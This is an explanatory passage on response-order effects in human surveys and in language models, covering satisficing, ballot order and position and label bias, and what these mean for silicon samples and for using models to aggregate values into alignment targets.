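# Response-order effects and the use of language models to represent human values and opinions

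## What is proposed, and what a response-order effect is

A response-order effect is a change in the answers to a survey question caused only by the order of its options. Pew Research Center (2019) describes a checklist of traits on which order alone changed the share of people who ticked a trait by 15 percentage points.

Language models also show response-order effects. This matters because researchers and companies now ask models survey questions instead of asking people, and treat the answers as an estimate of public opinion or a guide to what AI systems should value.

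### The effect in surveys of people

Between 1995 and 2000 the polling firm Gallup ran hundreds of small experiments inside its telephone surveys. Interviewers read a two-option question to about half of the respondents in one order and to the rest in the reverse order. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, pooled 548 of these experiments. Their measure is a subtraction:

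d = (share choosing an option when it comes last) − (share choosing it when it comes first)

A positive d is a recency effect, a pull towards the options listed last, and a negative d is a primacy effect, a pull towards those listed first. The average d across the experiments was +2.19 percentage points. An option with 50% support over the two orders together would therefore get about 51.1% when read last and 48.9% when read first. The rival option moves the other way, so the gap between them changes by twice d, more than four points, which is enough to change which side has the majority on a closely divided question.

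About 19% of the individual experiments had a statistically significant recency effect and under 2% a significant primacy effect, while the rest showed neither. The 15-point effect on the checklist question is also unusual, since Pew Research Center found an average effect of 3 points for "select all that apply" questions across 21 surveys of its own panel. The direction of the effect depends on the medium. According to Pew's *Writing Survey Questions*, a guide to questionnaire design, people surveyed by telephone tend to choose options they heard late in the list, while people who read the list themselves tend to choose options near the top. The usual explanation is satisficing, which means settling for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one.

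To counter response-order effects, pollsters routinely shuffle the options for each respondent when the options have no natural order. When the options form a scale, shuffling would confuse people, so pollsters reverse the scale for half the sample. In one of its abortion questions, for example, Pew Research Center has half the respondents start from "legal in all cases" and the other half from "illegal in all cases". Asking in different orders and averaging the results is called counterbalancing, and an option's average share across the orders is its order-balanced share. According to the guide, individual answers still carry the effect, but no option gets a systematic advantage from it.

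Response-order effects are easily confused with question-order effects and wording effects, which also change survey results. A question-order effect comes from the questions asked earlier. In October 2003, 45% of Pew's respondents favoured legal agreements giving gay couples the rights of married couples when the question followed one about gay marriage, compared with 37% when it did not. A wording effect comes from the text of the question itself. In January 2003, 68% favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. A respondent could justify answering the two Iraq questions differently, because the longer one raises a consideration the shorter one left out. But the order of two options is no reason to prefer one of them, so a response-order effect raises doubts about whether the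 answers express a view.

### How a language model answers a multiple-choice question

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability, p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To ask a model a survey question, a researcher writes the question and its options into the prompt, usually with a label such as A or 1 before each option, and asks for the label of the chosen one. A base model has learned only to predict text, so researchers tend to phrase the survey as a document for it to continue. They can ask an instruction-tuned model directly, because it has been trained further to follow instructions and human preferences.

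One way to get an answer is first-token readout, which needs only a single query. The researcher looks at the probabilities of A, B and C as the next token and treats them as the model's distribution of answers. Suppose A has probability 0.45, B 0.30 and C 0.05, with the remaining 0.20 spread over tokens that are not answers. Dividing each probability by 0.80, the total for the three labels, gives 56%, 38% and 6%.

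The alternative is to let the model write its answer, note which option it names, repeat the query many times and count. Researchers have little choice but to do this when a company does not disclose the probabilities, or when the model reasons at length before it answers. The count then depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) point out in *Out of One, Many* that if two answers have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a model at a temperature near zero gives the first practically every time. Reordering the options can therefore flip practically every sampled answer even if it shifts the probabilities by only two or three percentage points, a change too small to notice in the probabilities themselves.

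Both methods give the model a list of options, so it may choose an option because of its place in the list (a position pull) or because of the letter or number attached to it (a label pull). Some researchers avoid the list. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method from the firm PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive in which the model answers in free text, and software then places the answer on a rating scale by its similarity to reference statements.

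A persona prompt is a description of a person that the researcher puts before the question. The model, now a simulated respondent, answers as that person would, as far as it can. A set of simulated respondents is a silicon sample. Argyle and colleagues wrote their personas as short first-person backstories, with lines such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican." Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, use a more elaborate prompt that combines an instruction, a persona, up to three earlier answers by the same simulated respondent, and the question with its choices. Because models favour particular labels, Kumagae and Kaneko shuffle any choices that have no natural order.

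Personas also let a researcher correct for who writes on the internet. Write V for an answer (a vote, say) and B for a background. The share giving answer V in a population is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over the backgrounds B.

The model's training text has a skewed mix of backgrounds, so Argyle and colleagues take P(B) from a nationally representative survey and use the model only for P(V | B). This correction is sensible, but it doesn't remove response-order effects, because those bias the model's estimate of P(V | B). If the model favours option A for every persona, it will still do so when the mix of personas is right.

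### Simulating a population

The first proposed use of language models is as a substitute for survey respondents. Argyle and colleagues prompted GPT-3, the base model that OpenAI released in 2020, with the backgrounds of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. In their vote study, the model completed the sentence "In 2016, I voted for", and they recorded the probability of each candidate's name. GPT-3's estimate of Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote in 2016 was 43.2%, compared with 47.7% among the human respondents. The simulated vote matched the same person's reported vote in 87% of cases, though agreement was poor for people with no leaning towards either party.

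That design has no list of options, so it has no response-order effect in the strict sense. Their last study does list options. An "Interviewer" in the prompt reads out each question with its answer options, and the model has to supply a person's twelfth answer after seeing the other eleven. The study tested whether the model reproduces the links between attitudes, for instance between church attendance and ideology. The simulated links differed from the human ones by an average of −0.026 on Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1.

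Silicon samples were proposed mainly for work done before a survey is run, such as testing question wordings and deciding which relationships to study further. The idea has spread much further. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data* (2025) counted more than 1,300 citations of the paper that proposed it.

A model can also be given a richer persona than demographics alone. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, starting with their life stories. They then put each participant's transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a model's prompt and had the model answer as that person. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. With the interview and the person's other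 survey answers in the prompt, the model matched 72.8% of the person's answers to held-out items from the General Social Survey. With demographics alone it matched 60.4%, hardly better than always guessing the sample's most common answer (59.3%). The right benchmark is below 100%, because participants repeated their own answers only 79.5% of the time two weeks later.

In 2026 people use silicon samples for opinion polls and market research, for piloting surveys, and for guessing how hard-to-recruit groups would react. *S²-MAS* (2026) offers 500 million personas. Political campaigns can buy simulated focus groups of invented voters or of "digital twins" of real individuals. For *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed the Yale researcher Claudio Novelli, who would let a party use these groups for internal brainstorming but not for deciding on an alliance. *Silicon Samples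 and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) supports his caution, finding that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly and do worst for groups such as Republicans and Black adults.

### Reading off the model's own opinions

A researcher can also leave out the persona and ask the model the question directly. The answers then describe the model, or at least its default behaviour, and the researcher examines whose views they resemble. Two collections of questions established this approach in 2023, OpinionQA by Santurkar and colleagues and GlobalOpinionQA by Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. According to Kumagae and Kaneko, OpinionQA compares models with the American public on 1,498 questions from Pew surveys, and GlobalOpinionQA makes the same kind of comparison across more than 60 countries.

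OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA both compare the model's distribution of answers with the human one on each question. OpinionQA uses the 1-Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn the model's distribution into the human one. For example, if people divide 40, 30, 20 and 10% on a four-point scale from "very good" to "very bad", and a model divides 50, 30, 10 and 10%, then 0.10 of the probability has to move two steps, so the distance is 0.20. GlobalOpinionQA's score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. It is 1 for identical distributions and falls as they overlap less, regardless of which options are next to each other on the scale.

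Neither score shows why a model's distribution differs from the human one. In the example above, the model's extra 10 points for "very good" might reflect optimism in its training text or a tendency to choose the first option. Reversing the scale would help distinguish these explanations.

### Combining many views into an alignment target

The most ambitious use is to help decide what AI systems should do. An alignment target is whatever an AI system is trained or instructed to conform to, such as stated preferences, a set of values or a collective decision. A value aggregator is a system that uses a model to combine many people's views into one statement, ranking or rule, which can serve as an alignment target.

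Jan Leike's *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023) set out an early and unusually complete design. Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, observed that a company's staff decide by themselves how a chatbot should handle, say, a question about abortion. He wanted to involve the public, and modeled his process on the mini-public, a small group of randomly chosen citizens who study an issue, discuss it and decide. The proposal has four steps.

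1. Collect value questions. Staff pick out chatbot conversations in which the right reply depends on values, such as politically sensitive topics, grey areas of the content policy and disputed defaults. Maths problems and most factual questions stay out.
2. Record people deliberating. Participants with varied backgrounds work through these questions, use an AI assistant to establish the facts, argue with each other and reach a compromise or a decision. Each also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views, because Leike considers demographics a poor guide to what someone thinks.
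3. Train a model to imitate them. Developers fine-tune a language model on the recordings so that, given a participant's background text, it deliberates as that participant did. The best check is whether a simulated mini-public reaches the decisions of a real one, which is also the most expensive check.
4. Simulate. When a new value question comes up, copies of the model, each with a different background, deliberate on it. An aggregation rule then turns the outcome into one answer.

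For the rule in step 4, Leike considers debate until the participants compromise, an ordinary or ranked vote, and quadratic voting, which lets people put more weight on the issues they care about most. Quadratic voting gives people a reason to trade votes with each other, but a simulation can prevent this. He also imagines a button in ChatGPT for disputing a reply. Pressing it would start a simulated mini-public to debate whether the reply was appropriate, and the user could read the debate or join it. If the mini-public decided that the reply was inappropriate, the case could go to human reviewers and then be used in training.

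Leike offered this as an inexpensive approximation to human deliberation, with people still involved in every important decision. He also connected it to coherent extrapolated volition, an older idea in alignment theory that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. He listed several weaknesses: most people would never take part, no one would be clearly responsible for a bad verdict, models carry stereotypes, and the result depends heavily on the aggregation rule. He therefore suggested rerunning deliberations with different participants and different rules to see whether the result holds. He did not suggest varying the order of the options, although a simulated vote between listed proposals is a multiple-choice question.

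Other designs keep more of the human input. In generative social choice, which Fish, Gölz and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model drafts statements on an issue and predicts, from what each participant has said, how much that person would agree with each one. An algorithm then selects a few statements so that every sizeable group with a common view has one it can support. The model makes the list of candidates open-ended, whereas classical social choice theory, the study of rules for combining preferences, usually starts from a fixed list.

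The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, is a mediator for real groups. Participants write down their opinions on a question. One model drafts several possible group statements, another predicts how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule uses the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. In studies with 5,734 people, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. It grew out of a system that Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. Leike's post cites that work as a first step in the direction he proposes. *What are human values* (2024) proposes a different way to build an alignment target, in which a chatbot interviews people about what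 matters to them and the results go into a "moral graph" of values.

### Why anyone would want this

The plainest argument for simulating people with language models is cost. Argyle and colleagues paid $29 in model fees for their first study, $75 for the vote study and $1,428 for the study with twelve questions. Leike estimates that a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison slightly understates the cost of simulation, since the backstories came from an expensive human survey and Park's participants each sat through a two-hour interview. Once that data has been collected, though, asking the same simulated people another question is cheap.

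A citizens' assembly takes weeks or months, while a simulated one could finish in minutes or hours. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, by the developers of the Habermas Machine, considers a related question about deliberation among real people. It asks whether AI could ease a "trilemma" in which broad participation, meaningful discussion and political equality conflict.

A persona prompt can also describe anybody, including people in groups that pollsters struggle to recruit and people with combinations of traits that no panel contains. Leike counts this as a strength. He also says that simulations are likely to be worse for rare views, and that one can validate a simulated participant only by comparing it with a real person of that background. Simulations are therefore hardest to check for the people whom surveys miss.

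The argument that there are too many questions for the public to decide is harder to rebut. The public could write principles for an AI system through a democratic process, but it could not apply them to every training example that requires them. Leike has millions of value questions in mind, and for nearly all of them the realistic alternative to simulating the public is that the company's staff decide or nobody does.

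Some critics would object even to a perfectly accurate simulation. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that taking part in democratic procedures is valuable in itself, and that language models should not be used in formal decision-making, though they may help informal public debate. The objection from response-order effects is narrower and easier to test.

The argument is that if a model's answer changes when the same options are listed in a different order, the answer partly reflects the layout of the prompt and cannot be treated as anyone's opinion or value. A system that counts such answers as votes, or trains an AI to conform to them, makes its result depend partly on an arbitrary ordering.

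Defenders can reply that people show the same effect, and that pollsters have long treated it as an ordinary measurement error. Pollsters vary the order of the response options and average the answers, and anyone who surveys a model can do the same with a few more queries.

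## Why people's answers depend on the order of the options

The defenders' comparison with people is only as good as our understanding of what causes order effects in people and how large they usually are.

### Settling for an acceptable answer

People who answer an opinion question carefully interpret the question, search their memory for relevant information, combine what they find into a judgement, and report that judgement by choosing one of the options. Schwarz, Strack and colleagues (1990), in *The Impact of Administration Mode on Response Effects in Survey Measurement*, add that people may edit their answer before giving it, for example to make a better impression on the interviewer.

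People often work out an opinion only when someone asks for it, and they use the options to do so. If they came to the options with a finished opinion, the order would hardly matter, because they would look for the option that matched it. Schwarz and Hippler (1990), in *Response Alternatives*, give the example of a question about what is important in a job. Respondents mentioned security 13% less often when they answered in their own words than when it was on a list of options. Presumably the list reminded some of them of security.

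The theory of satisficing, which dates back to the economist Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s, explains how order affects this process. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, applied the idea to surveys, where respondents lose almost nothing by giving a merely acceptable answer. Krosnick developed it into a general theory of survey answers in 1991. In what he called weak satisficing, people still go through all four steps, but they think mainly of reasons in favour of the option they are considering and stop at the first option that seems acceptable. In the more extreme form, they skip the memory search and the judgement and may just say "don't know".

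Krosnick's theory predicts more satisficing when the task is difficult and less when people have the ability and motivation to answer well. A question can be difficult because its wording is hard to follow, it requires a long search of memory, the considerations are hard to weigh, or none of the options quite fits. Researchers usually measure ability by education or vocabulary. Motivation is lower towards the end of a long interview, and it also depends on the topic. *Satisficing*, an early paper on the theory, links satisficing to topics that respondents consider unimportant. Difficulty should also matter more when ability is low, since a convoluted question is a bigger obstacle for people who struggle with language.

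### Reading and hearing the options

When people read a list of options on a card, they tend to favor the early ones, which is called a primacy effect. They usually start at the top and think of reasons to choose the first options before they have any others to consider. By the time they reach the eighth option, their minds are full of thoughts about the first seven, and they may already have settled on one. They may also use the early options as the standard for judging the later ones.

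Listening is different because the interviewer controls the pace. People cannot think about the first option for long before they hear the second. The interviewer stops and waits only after the last option, so people are thinking about that option when they look for reasons to choose something. They also remember it best at that moment. The result is a recency effect.

Schwarz, Strack and colleagues checked this prediction against decades of experiments by the Allensbach Institute, a West German polling organisation. They found 54 questions where the institute had varied the order of two or three options, and 22 of these (about 40%) showed a significant effect. When people read the options on cards, every significant effect was a primacy effect. For example, 64% said that government rather than private charity should play the main role in social welfare when "government" came first, compared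 with 50% when it came second. When interviewers read the options out, recency effects were typical. For example, 48% said they would rather read a humorous novel than a serious one when the humorous novel came first, compared with 53% when it came second.

In some of the experiments, interviewers read the options aloud and then handed over a card listing them. These experiments mostly produced recency, which suggests that people had made up their minds while listening and paid little attention to the card. The institute used different questions for cards and for reading aloud, which makes the two harder to compare, but the pattern was consistent across many unrelated topics. So if a postal survey and a telephone survey list the same options in the same order, the postal survey will favour the first option and the telephone survey the last, and their results can differ even if opinion is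 the same.

### Memory, persuasion and contrast

A simpler explanation for response-order effects is that people forget some of the options. Immediately after hearing a long list, people remember the end of it best, because the last items are still in short-term memory. After a delay, they remember the beginning best, because the first items had the best chance of entering long-term memory. Schwarz and Hippler doubt that this explains much. Survey respondents answer immediately, so memory should favour the last options, yet most experiments with long lists have found primacy. The lists are usually on cards that people can keep looking at, so they do not need to remember the options. Order effects also occur with only two or three options, which almost anyone can remember. Memory may still contribute when an interviewer reads out a long or complicated list.

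In *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann (1992) tried to explain many apparently inconsistent findings. Their model treats each option as a short persuasive argument. The longer people think about an argument, the more points they think of in its favour if they find it plausible, and the more flaws they find if they don't. For plausible options, the model predicts the same effects as satisficing, which are primacy in reading and recency in listening. For implausible options, it predicts the reverse. Readers should be less likely to choose an option they find implausible when it is at the top of the list, where it gets the most thought.

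Under the persuasion model, a response-order effect can exist without changing the overall result much. If a printed list starts with a liberal position, liberals should choose it more often than if it came last, and conservatives less often. In a sample with similar numbers of each, the two effects cancel out and the total barely changes. A reanalysis of the Allensbach data gave some support to this, although what people found plausible had to be inferred from their attitudes. Schwarz and Hippler themselves left open whether the persuasion model would do much better than the memory explanation.

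A contrast effect can look like primacy or recency but has a different cause. In a German survey, people chose foods they considered typically German from a list. They were more likely to choose noodles or potatoes if rice came earlier in the list, because those foods seemed more German next to rice. In a similar study, people rated various drinks as more typically German after vodka than after beer. The effect depends on which options come before a given option, rather than on its place in the list. Reversing a list changes both, so an experiment that only reverses the list cannot show which one changed people's answers.

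### An experiment on values

Krosnick and Alwin tested the satisficing account on a question about values, so their experiment is especially relevant to using survey answers as a guide to what AI should value. In the 1984 General Social Survey, a large American survey, respondents saw a card listing 13 qualities that a child might have. They chose the three most desirable and then the single most desirable, followed by the three least important and then the least important of all. Of the people who answered in full, 905 saw the standard list and 446 saw it in reverse.

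The table gives the percentage of respondents who put each quality among their top three. It includes the qualities near the ends of the list and two from nearer the middle.

| Quality | Place in standard list | Place in reversed list | Chosen, standard list | Chosen, reversed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1 | 13 | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Tries hard to succeed | 2 | 12 | 19.1% | 14.6% |
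| Is honest | 3 | 11 | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Has good sense and sound judgment | 5 | 9 | 38.6% | 40.8% |
| Obeys parents | 9 | 5 | 30.7% | 36.8% |
| Is considerate of others | 11 | 3 | 24.9% | 39.5% |
| Is interested in how and why things happen | 12 | 2 | 17.9% | 24.9% |
| Is a good student | 13 | 1 | 6.5% | 16.4% |

All six qualities in the first three and last three places were more popular when they were near the top, by an average of 11.6 percentage points. These effects are large enough to change the ranking. Reversing the list left honesty first and good judgment second, but moved good manners from fifth place to eleventh and consideration for others from sixth to third. Good manners were slightly more popular than consideration with the standard list (26.4% against 24.9%), but consideration was ahead by 29 points with the reversed list. The order of the list therefore determined which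 of these two values Americans appeared to care about more.

The effect almost disappeared when people chose the least important qualities. Krosnick and Alwin suggest that this was because the list was now familiar and three items shorter. Only the share choosing good manners changed significantly, from 20.7% when it was first on the card to 25.8% when it was last.

To test the role of ability, Krosnick and Alwin combined education with the score on a ten-word vocabulary test. Order significantly affected all six qualities near the ends of the list among people with no college education and low vocabulary scores, but only one among people with some college education and high scores. This fits satisficing theory, since comparing 13 desirable qualities takes more effort for people who are less used to such tasks. The people who saw the standard list were better educated, so the assignment to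 the two lists was not fully random, but Krosnick and Alwin argue that this probably made the measured effect smaller.

Earlier research had found that people's choices mostly reflect a single dimension, with obedience and good manners at one end and independent judgment and curiosity at the other. Statistical analysis showed the same dimension in both groups, and each quality was related to it as strongly in one group as in the other. Placing a quality early in the list mainly added variation unrelated to this dimension. The conclusion that Americans differ in how much they value conformity therefore held when the order was reversed, even though the ranking of the qualities changed.

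Even so, the correlation between this dimension and income was −0.27 with the standard list and −0.46 with the reversed one. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and Krosnick and Alwin had no explanation for it.

### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Holbrook and colleagues used the Gallup telephone experiments to test the theory on a much larger scale, this time with people who heard the options. Each experiment had an average of 853 participants, or about 427 per group. With groups of this size, chance alone can easily produce a six-point difference on an evenly divided question, so a real effect of two points will usually not be statistically significant. This helps explain why relatively few of the experiments showed a significant recency effect, even though the average effect of 2.19 points is clear.

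The recency effect was larger among people with less education. It averaged 2.89 points among people who had not finished high school, 2.62 among those who had finished high school but not gone to college, and 0.57 among people with at least some college education. It was nearly the same for people under 65 (2.21 points) and older people (2.07). An earlier analysis had found larger effects among the elderly, but Holbrook and colleagues suspect that education explained this, because older Americans in the 1970s had on average spent fewer years in school.

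They rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 1, based on its number of sentences, words per sentence and letters per word. The recency effect was 1.8 points larger for every 0.1 increase in difficulty. As the theory predicts, this increase was largest for people without a high-school diploma (2.8 points) and close to zero for those who had been to college (0.1).

Options that were complete sentences also produced about 1.9 points more recency than single words. There was weaker evidence that mutually exclusive options, such as "friendly" and "not friendly", produced less recency than pairs such as "trustworthy" and "dangerous", which require a respondent to think about two separate ideas. The recency effect also grew by about 0.03 points with each earlier question in the interview, or roughly one point after 30 questions. This trend came from the longer interviews and was absent among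 experiments with 20 or fewer earlier questions.

The recency effect also depended on sentence structure. Some questions make clear that options will follow ("Which of the following…"). Others sound complete before the options are read, as in "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" The recency effect was about 1.5 points smaller for questions of the second kind, possibly because people start forming an answer in the short pause after the first sentence. Holbrook and colleagues timed the pauses in recordings of 71 interviews and found that this pause averaged 0.38 seconds, compared with 0.32 seconds between the options of a one-sentence question. The difference was small and only marginally significant.

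Less recency does not have to mean better answers. Let r be the share of people who would choose whichever option comes last, and f the share who would choose whichever comes first. Everyone else gives the same answer in both orders. The measured effect is then

d = r − f

An effect of 2.19 points could mean that 2.19% of people choose whichever option comes last and nobody chooses whichever comes first. The effect would be the same if 12.19% chose the last and 10% the first. The average effect is therefore a minimum for the share of people whose answer depends on the order. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that questions which sound complete early might simply divide satisficing respondents more evenly between the two options.

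Holbrook and colleagues also complained in 2007 that the vast majority of survey organisations, unlike Gallup, did not vary the order of their options. The defenders' point that pollsters know how to deal with the problem was therefore truer of the best pollsters at the time than of the industry as a whole.

### Ballot order

Elections are the clearest case of response-order effects with real consequences. Voters read the candidates' names in a list, so the theory predicts an advantage for those at the top. According to the Center for Civic Design's *Best Practices Ballot Order* (2025), some American states list the names alphabetically or by party, others draw lots, and some rotate the order from district to district. Rotation is useful for research because it puts the same candidates first in some places and further down in others.

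New York City rotated the order of candidates' names by precinct in its 1998 Democratic primary. *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes* (Koppell and Steen) found that in 71 of 79 contests, candidates received a larger share of the vote where they were listed first than where they were in any other position. In seven of those contests, the advantage of being first was larger than the winner's margin, so using the same order in every precinct might have decided the nomination.

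The size of the effect depends on the type of election. Ho and Imai (2008) found that in primaries, being listed first gained major-party candidates one to three percentage points and could double minor-party candidates' share of the vote. The gain was largest in nonpartisan races, at three points. In California's general elections, being listed first hardly affected major-party candidates' share. This is what one would expect if voters rely on position when they have little other information, because a party label gives them an easy reason to choose a name further down.

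Other estimates fit this pattern less well. MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects* describes a study of the 2000 presidential election in which George W. Bush's share in California was almost 10 points higher where he was listed first than where he was listed last, even though he was a well-known candidate with a party label in a race that voters cared about. The effect in other states was just under two points, and given the other evidence from California, the 10-point figure is better treated as an exception. In Ohio's less prominent races of 1992, order made a substantial difference in 48% of the 118 contests.

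A small gain in votes can have a larger effect on who wins, since many races are close. Meredith and Salant estimated this effect directly, and according to Kellogg Insight, being first on the ballot increased a candidate's chance of winning office by almost five percentage points. They also tested the usual explanation, satisficing, in which voters go down the list and stop at the first name they like. Satisficing accounted for only part of the advantage, so order effects probably have other causes too, even where its predictions are correct.

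Candidate order affects voters differently when they rank the candidates instead of choosing one. *Analyzing ballot order effects when voters rank candidates* used surveys and real elections from 2022 to study grid ballots, with candidates in rows and ranks in columns. Voters were less affected by a candidate's specific position, but some filled in the grid in a geometric pattern, such as a diagonal line. Randomizing the order of candidates prevents any one candidate from benefiting, but these voters still fill in patterns, and their rankings don't show what they wanted.

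### When the effect is negligible

In *Response-Order Effects for Self-report Questionnaires*, Mackinnon and Wang (2020) doubt that primacy matters much in practice when people fill in a questionnaire by themselves. They gave 774 people, mostly students at a Canadian university, 82 statements about their well-being and perfectionism. Half saw a five-point scale running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the other half saw it reversed.

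"Strongly agree" got 15% of the answers whether or not it came first, although Mackinnon and Wang had expected people to choose it more often when it did, as in their earlier study of questions about personality and drinking. "Strongly disagree" got slightly more answers when it came first (13% against 11%), but order explained less than 1% of the variation in the answers. As a substitute for measuring cognitive ability, the study also used a test in which people rate how familiar they are with 90 names and terms, some of them invented. People who were good at spotting the invented items were just as affected by order as the rest, contrary to what satisficing theory predicts, but Mackinnon and Wang concede that this test may be a poor measure of ability.

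Their result limits the theory more than it refutes it, since satisficing theory predicts a small effect for respondents like university students. The type of question also matters. Schwarz, Strack and colleagues had already noted that order effects are rare when the options form a rating scale. People know where to find their answer on an agree–disagree scale, especially after seeing the same five options dozens of times. A list of policies or values isn't ordered this way, so people have to consider each option to find the best one.

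Layout may also affect answers. Mackinnon and Wang used a grid, with several statements on each page and the options running from left to right. They cite an online survey of 22,910 students by Terentev and Maloshonok that used both grids and vertical lists. With the options in a vertical list below the question, 35% said they were completely new to the subject of a course when that option came first, compared with 30% when it came last. In a grid, students chose "strongly disagree" less often when it came first, the opposite of primacy.

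### A yardstick for language models

The experiments differ in format and in what they compare, so no single number describes the order effect in people. The table lists the main estimates, most of which compare an early position with a late one. Stanley Payne's 1951 estimate for lists in general, cited in *Eliminating order effects in association tasks*, instead uses the middle of the list as its baseline.

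| Format | Source | Typical effect of order |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, heard by telephone | Holbrook and colleagues | 2.2 points towards the last option |
| "Select all that apply", online panel | Pew Research Center | 3 points |
| Lists in general | Payne, cited in *Eliminating order effects in association tasks* | 6 points gained near the top and 2 near the bottom, compared with the middle |
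| 13 values on a card, choose three | Krosnick and Alwin | 12 points on average for values near the ends, 17 at most |
| Ballot in a primary or nonpartisan race | Ho and Imai | 1 to 3 points for first place, more for minor parties |
| Five-point agreement scale, students | Mackinnon and Wang | 0 to 2 points |

For an ordinary question with a few options, a reasonable estimate of the order effect is two to three percentage points. The effect is likely to be much larger when people with little formal education choose from a long printed list on which many options seem acceptable. On the telephone, it is largest for people with little formal education when the question is hard to follow and the options are full sentences. It is close to zero for college-educated people who answer simple questions or use a familiar scale.

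Any comparison of order effects in people and language models has to account for the question format. A 10-point shift on a two-option question would be more than four times the average among Gallup's respondents, but a 10-point shift when a value moves from one end of a 13-item list to the other would be about what Krosnick and Alwin found in people.

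## How the order of options enters a language model's answer

Satisficing theory attributes order effects in people to limited effort. A language model doesn't get tired or bored, and it processes every option before it answers. Order can still affect the answer, because the model processes text in one direction and because it usually has to answer with a label instead of the option itself.

### Why order matters without fatigue

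In most language models, each token can draw information only from itself and the tokens before it, a restriction called causal masking. The model therefore processes option A with no information about B, C or D, but has information about all three by the time it gets to D. Linzhuo Li points out in *Old Experience Helps* (2025) that such a model never evaluates the options independently, since information from the early ones accumulates and affects how it processes the later ones.

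A model does this processing in many layers, and each layer adds to the influence of early text. Suppose each of three options were a single token, and each token took equal amounts of information from itself and every token before it. After one layer, the third token would get a third of its information from each option. The second layer mixes the results of the first, so the third token would get 61% of its information from the first option, 28% from the second, and 11% from the third.

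Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version of this for simplified networks. Write P(i, j) for the share of token i's information that comes from token j after t layers. For every j after the first token,

P(i, j) ≤ C(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The right-hand side shrinks with every layer, and faster for later tokens, so in a network of unlimited depth all the information would come from the first token.

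Real models are less extreme. They also encode token positions, usually in a way that weakens the connection between distant tokens, which favours the text closest to the answer. Their residual connections carry each token's own information from layer to layer. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) accounts for all of this and predicts that the beginning and end of a text often have more influence than the middle. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, its predictions had about 85% less error than those of simpler versions of the theory.

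*Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained several networks to recall lists of items and found evidence that one-directional processing causes primacy. A network that processed the list from left to right recalled the beginning almost perfectly and tended to start with the first item. T5, whose encoder can use the whole list at once, was about equally likely to start recalling at any point in the list.

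However, an early option could strongly affect the language model's processing and still not be chosen. Similarly, in the persuasion model, people who think longer about an implausible option find more flaws in it. The theory therefore explains why order can matter, but not which option will benefit.

### From the list to a label

To answer "B", a model has to select an option and then find its label. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, call the ability to match options with labels "symbol binding". In one of their examples, GPT-3 chose A when the options were listed as pizza, lollipop and French beans, and again when pizza and French beans were swapped, so its answer changed from pizza to French beans.

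They measured this ability by asking each question with its four options in all 24 orders and finding the option the model chose most often. The score is the share of orders in which the model chose that option. A model that always answers "A" scores only 25%, because each option has the label A in a quarter of the orders. The score doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so it would also work for opinion questions.

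On 100 science questions, GPT-2 and a smaller InstructGPT model scored close to 25%. Codex and the largest InstructGPT model, both of which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further, scored about twice as high as GPT-3. These results suggest that both size and further training matter. In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) also identify weak binding as the main reason that models still favour certain answers after fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions. Training that improved binding greatly reduced this bias.

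Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for the two steps inside two small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using probes, which are simple classifiers that make predictions from a model's internal activations. Right after the last option, a probe could predict the winning option's position in the list. When the researchers shuffled the labels but left the options in place, a probe could not predict which label the model would give until just before the answer.

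Position pull could therefore arise when the model selects an option, and label pull when it finds that option's label. This is plausible, but Wong and colleagues measured neither pull, and larger models may work differently.

### Separating position pull from label pull

In an ordinary list the first option is always labelled A, so a model that often answers "A" may favour the letter or the first position. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports results for Llama-30B on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The model's accuracy was 68.2% when the correct answer was always moved to A and 41.2% when it was always moved to D. Either the letter or the position could explain the difference, because moving the answer changed both.

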